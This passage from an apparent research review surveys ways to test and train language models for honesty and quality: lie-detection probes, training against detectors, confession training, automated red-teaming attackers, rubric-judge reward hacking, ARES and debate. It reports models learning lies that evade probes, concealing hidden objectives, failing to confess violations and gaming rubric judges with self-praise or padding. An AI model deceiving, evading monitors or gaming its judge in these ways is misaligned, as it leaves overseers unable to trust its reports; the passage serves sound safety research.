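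The 0.797 is somewhat too high, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe after seeing its test results. Artificial tests of 16 known kinds of deception, such as bluffing and forgery, provide better evidence. For 12 of them, the probe made for that kind beat the general probe. No single probe covered every kind well, so developers need to know in advance what kind of deception to expect, which is difficult when an attacker keeps inventing new pressures.

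The general probe also gave false alarms, often flagging harmless fiction. It flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a denial.

Probes trained directly on labelled answers from one collection did almost perfectly on other answers from the same collection, with an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. But they may have learned to recognise the setting rather than the lie. Hopkins and colleagues found signs of this in another kind of detector, a language model fine-tuned to say whether it had lied. Its AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in its training, but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds. Training on one claimed inability helped it detect another, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

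Lies trained into a model seem even harder to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly. For three detectors based on activations or on the probabilities of a model's replies, the median fell from 0.81–0.85 on lies induced by a prompt to 0.50–0.65 on lies from fine-tuning. A judge that read the model's private reasoning still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm what the models believed.

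Cooney and colleagues point out a circularity in every test of this kind. To test a lie detector, researchers need cases in which a model certainly believes the opposite of what it says, but identifying those cases is itself lie detection. The tests can therefore include only lies that someone already knows how to detect in some setting.

A judge can also use its own knowledge as a stand-in for the defender's. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, describes this as a strength. This works if both models know the same things. If the judge knows more, it will mistake some of the defender's honest errors for lies.

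### Searching for pressures and incentives

An attacker can use an estimate of what the defender believes to search for situations where the defender contradicts it. In the hotel example, the attacker might tell the assistant that the manager counts bookings, or that the assistant has already promised the guest an open pool.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure prompt in MASK, which give an idea of the range:

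- denying a well-known fact
- denying a fact that the prompt has given the model in private
- standing by a falsehood the model has already told
- inventing or altering statistics
- continuing a draft that contains falsehoods
- writing disinformation on request

The last two are weaker evidence that the model is being dishonest towards the user, because the user asked for the false text. They may still matter for other readers.

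As with sycophancy, the attacker's reward could be how much more often the defender departs from its usual neutral answer under pressure than without it. But the attacker can still earn an undeserved reward by supplying fake evidence that changes the defender's belief or by setting up a fictional scenario.

Ren and colleagues told their human writers not to claim in prompts that new evidence had come to light, and not to use obviously fictional settings or silly falsehoods. An attacker would need similar rules and a judge to enforce them. As a further check, the judge could ask the defender afterwards, out of character, whether its statement was true. If the defender stands by it, the prompt may have changed its belief. The judge could also repeat the prompt without the incentive. If the falsehood remains, the incentive probably didn't cause it.

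Writing good pressure prompts automatically has been difficult. In early experiments, Ren and colleagues found that machine-written prompts were poor and too similar to one another, so people wrote all the prompts in MASK. Current models would probably do better, but they would still have to avoid writing prompts that look like tests.

The defender's own neutral answer can serve as the training target, as it does in consistency training. Without such a target, a defender trained only on the MASK score could learn to dodge questions, because MASK doesn't count a dodge as a lie. A hotel assistant, for example, could learn to answer every awkward question with "Please contact reception." The judge would need to reward a clear, honest answer above a dodge unless there is a good reason to withhold the answer, such as confidentiality.

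### Training with a lie detector

If a lie detector helps decide the reward, a model could learn either to be honest or to tell lies that the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied which happens. They used fixed prompts and no attacker.

Language models wrote about 65,000 examples for the experiment, each with some background facts, a question about them, and one truthful and one deceptive reply. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The background says that the app recently recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive reply denies any incident. A reply counts as deceptive if it directly contradicts the background, so the experiment avoids most of the difficulty of estimating what the model believes.

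The experiment had four steps:

1. A probe learned to detect lies from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, using correct labels for 5% of the examples.
2. The probe checked the remaining examples. A simulated labeller then chose between the two replies, based on a value of 2 for a lie the probe missed, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie it caught. The labeller therefore preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.
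3. The model trained on these choices in one of two ways. With DPO, it learned from the existing pairs of replies. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, it wrote its own replies, and a reward model trained on the labeller's choices scored them.
4. GPT-4o, which agreed with human labels 91% of the time, judged how many of the trained model's replies were deceptive.

The table gives three typical results.

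| Training method | Lies caught by the probe during labelling (%) | Deceptive replies after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95 | 8 |
| GRPO | 57 | 93 |
| DPO | 82 | 15 |

With GRPO, deception increased abruptly as the probe got worse. When the probe caught fewer than about 70% of lies, more than 85% of the model's replies were deceptive, and nearly all of those evaded the probe. With DPO, deception increased gradually but stayed below 25% for realistic probes.

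A short calculation helps explain why GRPO produced so many lies. If the probe catches a share $t$ of lies, the average value of a lie is

$$2(1-t)-t=2-3t$$

This is less than 1, the value of telling the truth, whenever $t$ is above one third. A model that told the same mixture of lies as the dataset would therefore do better by being honest, even if the probe caught only half of them. But with GRPO the model tries many replies and learns which lies the probe misses, so the probe's average catch rate no longer applies. With DPO the model has much less opportunity to do this, because it learns only from existing replies.

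Two other choices made honesty more likely. The first was to accept more false alarms, which made the probe more sensitive. It caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful replies, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. The second was to use a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which was mostly honest. With the less sensitive probe, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of replies were undetected lies. The penalty mattered much less with the more sensitive probe.

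The thresholds probably depend on the dataset and the assumed preference for undetected lies, and Cundy and Gleave tested only small models. The GRPO results are more relevant to adversarial search because most of the games described so far train the defender on its own answers. An attacker would add a further risk if it moved training towards prompts on which the detector is unreliable. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first.

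*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in programming tasks where models could cheat on tests. Strong penalties for both triggering the detector and moving away from the starting model could produce honest models, but other settings led to evasion. Training reinforces whatever the judge rewards. For example, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used adversarial training to make a research model conceal an objective.

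### Training a model to report on itself

Developers can also train a model to say whether it has been honest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school subjects. The model answers a question correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

The tests were very different from the training. In one, the model was instructed to book a group's travel only on American Airlines, although this cost far more, and to keep this objective secret. Across four such tasks, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective when asked directly. The fine-tuned model nearly always did, and it made false confessions in at most 1% of cases. In longer questioning, it revealed 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task.

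Another of their experiments suggests that the judge of a self-report needs to know what the model believes as well as what is true. They chose very hard questions to which GPT-4.1 usually gave the same wrong answer. When they trained the model to correctly call that answer false, most of the improvement in honesty on the later tests disappeared. Training it instead to call the answer true, as it seems to have believed, brought much of the improvement back. Rewarding accurate reports may therefore teach little honesty if the model doesn't believe them.

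The fine-tuned model still carried out its secret objectives about as often as before. It also followed the developer's instructions less often when a user's instructions conflicted with them, with compliance falling from 72% to 61%. Since it had been instructed to keep quiet, some of its confessions may reflect a general weakening of obedience. The hidden objectives were also written in the prompt, and a model may be unable to describe an objective it acquired in training.

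In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers the user and then, on request, writes a confession that lists what it should have done and whether it did it. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting a fault.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its violations.

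OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both its answers and its confessions. The judge's scores for the answers went up while their true quality went down, but the confessions became more accurate. By the end, the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this is because telling the truth is easier than inventing a story that will satisfy the judge. That may not be true for a more capable model that can invent such stories easily. The theory that debate favours honesty relies on a similar assumption. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, with a relatively small amount of training.

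A confession can include only what the model has noticed. In OpenAI's tests, most missing confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't recognised. Hopkins and colleagues describe models that chose a wrong answer because it had a star beside it, then gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star. Such a model may not know why it chose the answer. They also found that models spotted lies better when asked whether "the assistant" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?"

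False confessions are a problem too. Llama 3.3 70B, without any special training, admitted to hidden goals and similar faults on 17–27% of the questions Cooney and colleagues asked, though as far as anyone knows, it had none of those faults. A confession from such a model means little unless researchers also know how often it confesses falsely.

An attacker could search for prompts on which the defender breaks an instruction and then fails to confess. The judge would need separate evidence of the violation, such as a program's word count. Using confessions to improve the answers is riskier. If a confession lowered the reward for the answer, training would discourage confessing. If developers used confessions only to choose prompts for further training, that training would tend to remove only the faults the model confesses.

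## Open-ended quality, where the judge works from written criteria

Most requests to an assistant have no answer key. Someone who wants advice on a cough, a plan for a school fair or a letter to a landlord would be happy with many different answers. The usual judge for such requests is a language model with a rubric. A person, or more often another language model, writes the criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. The judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is

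$$R(y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k(y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. SEIF's judge worked in much the same way, with one criterion for each constraint in the instruction.

A rubric can cover anything someone can put into words, so in principle an attacker can use it to search for any kind of bad answer. But the criteria may be poor, and the judge may misread them.

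### An attacker that accepts any goal

Most attackers learn from a classifier that recognises harmful content, so they look only for what the classifier covers. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, describe an attacker built at the chip maker NVIDIA that starts from a goal in plain language. Training goes as follows:

1. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, reads the goal, which might be to make a model write malware. It writes specific examples (such as a script that deletes every file in the home directory), ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for deciding whether an answer achieves the goal.
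2. The attacker, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, receives the goal with suggestions from step 1 and writes a prompt.
3. The target answers, and a judge applies the rubric. The judge is either Qwen3-8B or the target itself, and using the target generally worked better.
4. The attacker earns 1 if the prompt succeeds and 0 if it fails. It loses 0.2 if its output doesn't follow the required format.

The attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the goals it had trained on, up from 33.9% before training. Qwen3-235B judged these attempts with the same rubrics used for the training reward, so part of the gain could come from answers that satisfy a rubric without achieving the goal.

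The test on new goals is more convincing. Its judges were detectors from garak, an open-source tool for security testing. They are mostly programs that look for patterns in text, and they were not used in training. The success rate rose from 20.9% to 29.4%, and another version of the attacker, trained against Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8%. So an attacker can learn something general from rubrics that a language model wrote, though much of its skill seems specific to the goals it trained on.

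For some new goals, the success rate was zero both before and after training. The examples Qwen3-235B wrote had strayed so far from the original goal that the attacker targeted something the detector didn't check for. The same could easily happen with a vague goal about quality. A developer who wants to find answers that bury the main point might end up with an attacker that searches for long answers instead.

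Padmakumar and colleagues saw little reward hacking with this method. When they trained attackers on one goal at a time, with a garak detector supplying the reward, the attacks were simpler and exploited the detector more often. They suggest that the variety of goals and rubrics made reward hacking harder.

However, the goals mostly concern security, where it is often clear whether an attack has worked, such as when the answer contains malware. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a rubric judge could find a muddled explanation or a dull speech. The team also did not train a defender on the successful attacks, leaving that to future work.

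### Searching for kinds of question

An attacker that refines single prompts often ends up with wording that no ordinary user would type. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead search for categories of questions in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*. One category is "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If a model often answers questions in a category badly, real users will probably run into the problem.

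To keep the queries realistic, the researchers collected 1.4 million public user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each one in ten short sentences. They then trained one small model to write categories like those in the data and another to write queries that fit a category. The search changes which categories come up but never trains the query-writing model, so it doesn't push that model toward strange wording.

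The standard is 12 principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. Most concern harm, such as sexism or support for crime. Two concern honesty and forbid the assistant from claiming a personal history or a physical body, and another covers conspiracy theories. For each principle, a language model compared pairs of queries and answers and chose the worse violation. A reward model learned from these choices to give any answer a violation score.

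A second trained model filters queries by estimating how openly each one asks for bad behaviour. Queries that ask too openly get the lowest possible score. Without the filter, the search could succeed by asking for sexist jokes.

Rahn and colleagues tried two ways of searching. The first uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the categories. The second keeps the five worst answers found so far and asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet what their queries have in common. It then tries new queries that share some of those features, along with some random ones, and repeats. The second method resembles A3's search for what triggers caving.

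The table gives the average violation score in the best category that each method found for GPT-4.1 Mini, using about 100,000 queries.

| Principle | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Repeated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 1.5 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Illegal activity | −1.6 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.7 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

These scores have no natural unit, but a gap of 4 between two answers means the reward model predicts that a judge would call the higher-scoring one worse about 98% of the time. Both searches clearly beat random sampling by this measure. But the reward model that guided the search also scored the results, so some of the gap may come from its errors. Rahn and colleagues also left the filter out of this comparison, so the scores cover queries with open requests for bad behaviour.

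The published examples, which used the filter, are better evidence that the search finds real failures. The team tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba. In one category, users asked Claude Opus 4.1 for ten business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal. It suggested staging accidents for insurance fraud and putting the identities of legal cars onto stolen ones. This is a failure of helpfulness as well as harmlessness, because the users asked for something legal. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended improvised blades and lockpicks as prison survival tools, but it answered a similar query by recommending mental resilience and trustworthy relationships.

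Other examples look more like false alarms. When asked in Chinese for a timeline of the coming centuries, Llama 3.1 8B predicted that AI would become humanity's ruler. The principle prohibits threatening humanity or advocating AI supremacy, and a prediction does neither. In an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about a childhood in China. That is a false claim if the user wanted Claude's own experience, but it is a normal way to write a school essay. As with the vampire story, the judge identified a real feature of the response but did not show that it served the user badly.

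The categories can also show which details of a request matter. Rahn and colleagues found that a question about the future of technology was far more likely to draw talk of AI supremacy if it was in Chinese and asked for a list. They suspect that models learn accidental associations from training on separate datasets. They suggest that a developer who knows the category could generate many new queries of the same kind and train on them, but they haven't tried it.

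### When the judge misapplies the criteria

Finding failures with an imperfect judge is fairly safe, because people can check the results before anyone acts on them. Training on the judge's verdicts is riskier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways it goes wrong. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the criteria may omit something that matters.

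They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric, and used no attacker. The judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and, in others, GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model that costs much more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts did not influence training.

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

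| Questions | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | New credits that were wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o mini | 82.9 | 39, rising to 65 |
| Science | GPT-4o mini | 75.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 15–21 throughout |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 | 19–28 throughout |

GPT-4o mini judged medical answers tolerably well before the model was trained, agreeing with the panel on 83% of criteria and wrongly giving credit on only about 10%. By the end of training, about two thirds of the new credits were wrong, because the model had learned to produce the kinds of answer that this judge overrates. The rate of wrong credit also rose by about 25 points in training runs with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger model didn't avoid the problem.

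Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, then lost a quarter of its gain. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training, when it scored 0.316.

Judges wrongly credit answers in three ways, which are about equally common. For example, if a criterion says that an answer about a cough should recommend seeing a doctor after three weeks and explain why, a judge may accept an answer that gives the advice without the reason, assume the answer meant three weeks when it gave no period, or accept any mention of doctors. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions, so the stronger judge seems to have the same weaknesses to a smaller degree.

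Checking every answer with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The model writes some answers with the rubric, and the researchers measure how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This gap should shrink if training is teaching the model what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's scores. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, while GPT-4o mini's own scores kept rising.

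### Which weaknesses a model finds

An ordinary judge has many biases, which makes it hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a known bias to a rubric judge. One language model scored each answer as usual. Another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for itself or a particular format. Keeping the two scores separate let the researchers see when the model began to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

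They trained Qwen3-4B with each bonus, first on the instructions Peng and colleagues collected for VerIF and then on HealthBench. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus while its ordinary score levelled off or fell. The table shows the effect on its skills, with a dash for the two runs in which it never exploited the bonus.

| Training | IFBench, after training on instructions (%) | HealthBench, after training on health (%) |
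|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Rubric judge, no bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for a format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for phrases of blessing | – | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise lowered scores the most, leaving the model well below its starting point on both tests. This drop could fail to show up on a general test judged by a language model. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5%, slightly above the original model's 10.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge used in that test has similar preferences.

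The model took between 68 and 478 training steps to start exploiting a bonus, and it tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers. On the instruction data, the chosen words were slightly more common in successful answers and the model started exploiting them after 116 steps, whereas self-praise was less common in successful answers and took 478 steps. There are only six cases, but the pattern makes sense because training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers, so the model produces the feature more often and receives the bonus more often. This is a problem for rubrics, because habits such as covering many points often accompany good answers.

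Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which tricks a model would learn sooner by multiplying how often it produces each trick before training by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model writes 256 answers in each training step. A trick that appears in 4% of them and fools the judge 30% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step. A trick that appears in 0.3% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns fewer than one. The first should therefore take hold sooner, although an audit of the judge alone would single out the second.

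Of 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation, and in all 12 the model first exploited the trick with the highest product, as predicted. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. Developers could use this prediction to decide which of a judge's weaknesses to fix first.

Exploitation also happened only on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. With eight answers, of which the judge accepts a share $q$, an accepted answer's advantage is

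$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

This is about 0.5 if the judge accepts six of the eight and about 2.5 if it accepts only one, so a trick that works on a hard prompt has a much larger effect on the model. An attacker that keeps supplying hard prompts would therefore probably make exploitation more likely, though Lyu and colleagues didn't use one.

Their results may not carry over fully to rubrics. The judges compared mathematics answers with a reference, and the tricks were crude, such as replying with only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The model almost never gave such replies naturally, so the researchers had to add examples to its fine-tuning data. Tricks that work on a rubric judge, such as making more points in an answer, are much closer to what models already do.

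A judge may also favour answers like its own, a bias known as self-preference. If the defender shares the judge's faults, the judge will tend to miss them, and the attacker will get no reward for finding them.

Models that do well on standard tests can still fall short on open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. In an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on Epoch's rubric. The researchers say that judging models by the standards applied to people takes more work than most benchmarks. Grading this carefully would be hard for the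 many thousands of answers in a training run.

### What the criteria leave out

Suppose someone asks how to store leftover rice, and the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine are for points the answer should mention, such as cooling the rice quickly, and the tenth is for containing no false statements. A short, accurate answer covers the five most important points and scores 60%. A long answer covers all nine but adds that rice left out overnight is safe after a minute in the microwave. That is false, because reheating doesn't destroy one of the toxins that bacteria can leave in rice. A judge that applies the rubric correctly still gives the long answer 90%.

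A little notation separates the two problems. Let $\hat R(y)$ be the score that the judge gives an answer, $R(y)$ the score it would give if it applied every criterion correctly, and $Q(y)$ the answer's true quality on the same scale. Then

$$\hat R(y)-Q(y)=\left[\hat R(y)-R(y)\right]+\left[R(y)-Q(y)\right]$$

A stronger judge shrinks the first bracket. The second depends only on the rubric and the answer, so it would stay the same even with a perfect judge.

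Mahmoud and colleagues measured the second problem by asking the panel to compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Change after training |
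|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Language models are also imperfect judges of overall quality, but they tend to favour long answers, so their preference for the shorter originals is fairly convincing evidence that the originals were better.

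The rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to criteria that reward being correct or avoiding something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share it met of the criteria for correctness and avoidance fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational, and they haven't yet trained a model on rubrics that give more weight to errors.

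A better judge reduced the fall in overall quality. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But when the panel judged without the rubric, it still preferred the original model in all four runs. It did so even for the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, whose HealthBench score kept improving. HealthBench's criteria also mostly reward answers for what they include, so it isn't a very independent test of quality.

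An attacker rewarded for low rubric scores will therefore mostly find prompts where the defender's answer omits something on the rubric. Training on those failures would push the defender further towards long answers. To find what the rubric misses, the attacker would need to be rewarded for prompts on which the defender scores well when judged with the rubric and badly when judged without it.

### Rubrics that reward invented answers

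A rubric can also require a false claim. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 169 questions that press for a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. The right response is to explain what is missing. One question asks for a single probability, to one decimal place and without hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. According to the supplied evidence, no trials have tested it for prevention.

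A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric for this question that gave 20 points out of 100 for the answer "0.0%", reasoning that no trials means no effect. It gave another 15 for not expressing any uncertainty. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 and an honest explanation that the evidence gives no such figure scored 36, so a model trained on this rubric would learn to invent a number.

The full test works as follows:

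1. A language model sees the question and the evidence and writes a rubric. Nothing in its instructions mentions that the question may be unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5 reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores this answer and a prepared honest one against the rubric.
4. Claude Opus 5 checks the designed answer against a separate list of what the evidence does and doesn't support.

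A rubric fails if the designed answer breaks the rules on that list and still scores at least as high as the honest one. On 150 of the questions, the failure rates of 11 rubric writers ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4 mini. More capable models mostly wrote better rubrics, but none was reliable. Adding safety guidance to the instructions didn't solve the problem.

The exact failure rates are uncertain even in a careful study, because they depend on how the final check is set up. Qin and colleagues tried three setups on one model's rubrics for 45 of the harder questions, keeping the answers and scores the same. The failure rates were 33%, 76% and 67%. The 15 failures found with the first setup were also found with the other two, so some of the problem is clearly real.

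Rubrics based on the list of what the evidence supports never failed on those 45 questions. That is almost guaranteed, because the same list determines what counts as a failure. The result does show that someone who already knows why a question can't be answered can write a good rubric for it. A model writing a rubric for a new question usually has to work that out first, and an attacker would have good reason to look for questions where the model gets it wrong.

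### Repairing the judge along with the model

If training on a faulty judge teaches a model to exploit the judge's faults, one remedy is to search for those faults too and repair them first. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this by attacking a model and its reward model at the same time. The reward model learns from pairs of answers and doesn't use a rubric.

The attacker builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a task and a tactic. For example, it might write as a forensics expert who needs a realistic faked video for a courtroom demonstration. It also writes one harmful answer and one safe answer, which the reward model scores. The model under test writes its own answer, which a separate judge rates for harm. The model needs repair if its answer is harmful, and the reward model needs repair if it gives the attacker's harmful answer a high score. The worst case is when both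 fail, because ordinary training would then reinforce the harmful behaviour.

When an attack works, its ingredients become more likely to appear in later prompts. After the search, Liang and colleagues fine-tune the reward model on the pairs it misjudged, then use it to train the language model. Both stages include ordinary helpfulness data and examples of safe requests that sound dangerous.

ARES was tested on Qwen3-1.7B and compared with the same two-stage training on a large public set of safety data. All figures are percentages.

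| Test | Before | Public safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75 | 88 | 95 |
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 79 | 94 | 97 |
| Safe requests refused, XSTest | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| TruthfulQA | 75 | 71 | 73 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 52.0 | 50.9 | 51.8 |

ARES made the model safer with 4,000 examples than the public set did with 10,800. Repairing the reward model seems to account for a good part of this difference. When Liang and colleagues trained the model on 3,000 of ARES's prompts but left the reward model as it was, only 86% of the trained model's answers on HarmBench were safe. When they repaired both models, 2,000 examples were enough to reach 91%.

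But ARES searched only for harmful answers. It used TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval to check that the model hadn't lost other abilities, and those scores barely changed. ARES is therefore good evidence that repairing a reward model first can make safety training work better, but it provides no evidence about honesty or general quality.

ARES would be difficult to extend to open-ended quality because it relies on a judge that is better than the reward model it repairs. Such a judge exists for harm. On a sample of 100 answers, three researchers agreed with all of the "safe" verdicts and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. The attacker can also easily write a pair of answers in which one is clearly better when the subject is harm, since a refusal is nearly always better than instructions for a crime, but the difference between two essays is rarely so clear.

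Researchers could create clear pairs for quality by deliberately damaging a good answer, for example by inserting a false claim or three paragraphs of padding. The original should be the better answer, so any reward model that scores the damaged version higher needs repair. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to penalise faults that no rubric lists, but only the kinds that someone had thought to introduce.

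## Debate, where a critic helps the judge

A critic reads an answer and then argues to the judge about what is wrong with it, so it can catch faults that the rubric's writer didn't foresee. In the example about leftover rice, an answer with a dangerous mistake about reheating scored 90% on the rubric. A critic could point out that mistake, and the judge would then have only that claim to check.

An attacker and a critic both look for the defender's failures, but the attacker has to write prompts before the defender answers, while the critic searches the answer to a given prompt. If an attacker leads the defender into a mistake that the judge would miss, a critic can expose it. The critic can't find that mistake unless someone asks the question that produces it.

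### Attacker, defender, critic and judge

The two could work together in one loop:

1. The attacker writes a prompt, and a filter removes prompts that have no good answer.
2. The defender answers the prompt several times.
3. For each answer, the critic writes a short criticism or says that it found no serious fault.
4. The judge reads the prompt, the answer and the criticism, and gives the answer a score $r$ between 0 and 1.
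5. The defender's reward is $r$ and the critic's is $1-r$. The attacker's reward is the estimated regret.

If the attacker's reward were plain failure instead of regret, the zero-sum game from the start would gain one more player:

$$\max_{\pi_A,\,\pi_C}\;\min_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[J(x,y,c)\right]$$

Here $\pi_C$ is the critic's policy and $c$ is the criticism it writes. The attacker and the critic are on the same side, so both are rewarded for the same mistakes by the judge. If the judge accepts every criticism about ambiguous wording, the critic will learn to make that criticism and the attacker will learn to write ambiguous prompts. Rewarding the attacker with regret helps if the criticism works equally well against every answer, because all answers then get the same score and regret is zero.

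Developers need only the defender once training is over. The debate experiments described below all use fixed questions, so they test the defender, critic and judge without an attacker.

### Why a lie might be harder to defend than to refute

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the idea of training models through debate. In this zero-sum game, two models answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which model said the most useful true things. For example, when asked where to go on holiday, one model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The person can then decide by judging one claim about passports instead of comparing everything about the two places.

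Irving and colleagues rest the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Spelled out, the argument needs roughly five premises:

1. A false answer needs at least one false claim to support it.
2. The opponent can find a false claim.
3. By questioning that claim, the opponent can narrow the dispute to something the judge can check.
4. The judge then rules against the side that made the false claim, however good the rest of its case sounded.
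5. Training finds the strategies that win.

If all five hold, a lying model loses to an opponent that exposes it, and training models to win should make them honest.

The third premise has the best theoretical support. Suppose a model states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the judge has no time to count them. The opponent asks for the count in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, so the opponent picks a wrong half and asks again. After 20 halvings a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds one step.

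In the simplest case, with one answer and one criticism, a question $q$ has a winning answer if

$$\exists x\;\forall y\quad H(q,x,y)=1$$

This means that there is an answer $x$ that no criticism $y$ can make the judge $H$ reject. With more turns, the judge can settle much harder questions. Irving and colleagues prove that when the debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to quick computations can solve any problem in the class PSPACE, which includes finding perfect play in board games with a limited number of moves. Without debate, the same judge could handle only problems whose solutions are quick to check. However, the theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power.

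The main experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. The judge saw only six pixels of each image, and when those were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name its false digit in advance, and without that rule the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, so the experiment tests misleading selection of evidence more than lying.

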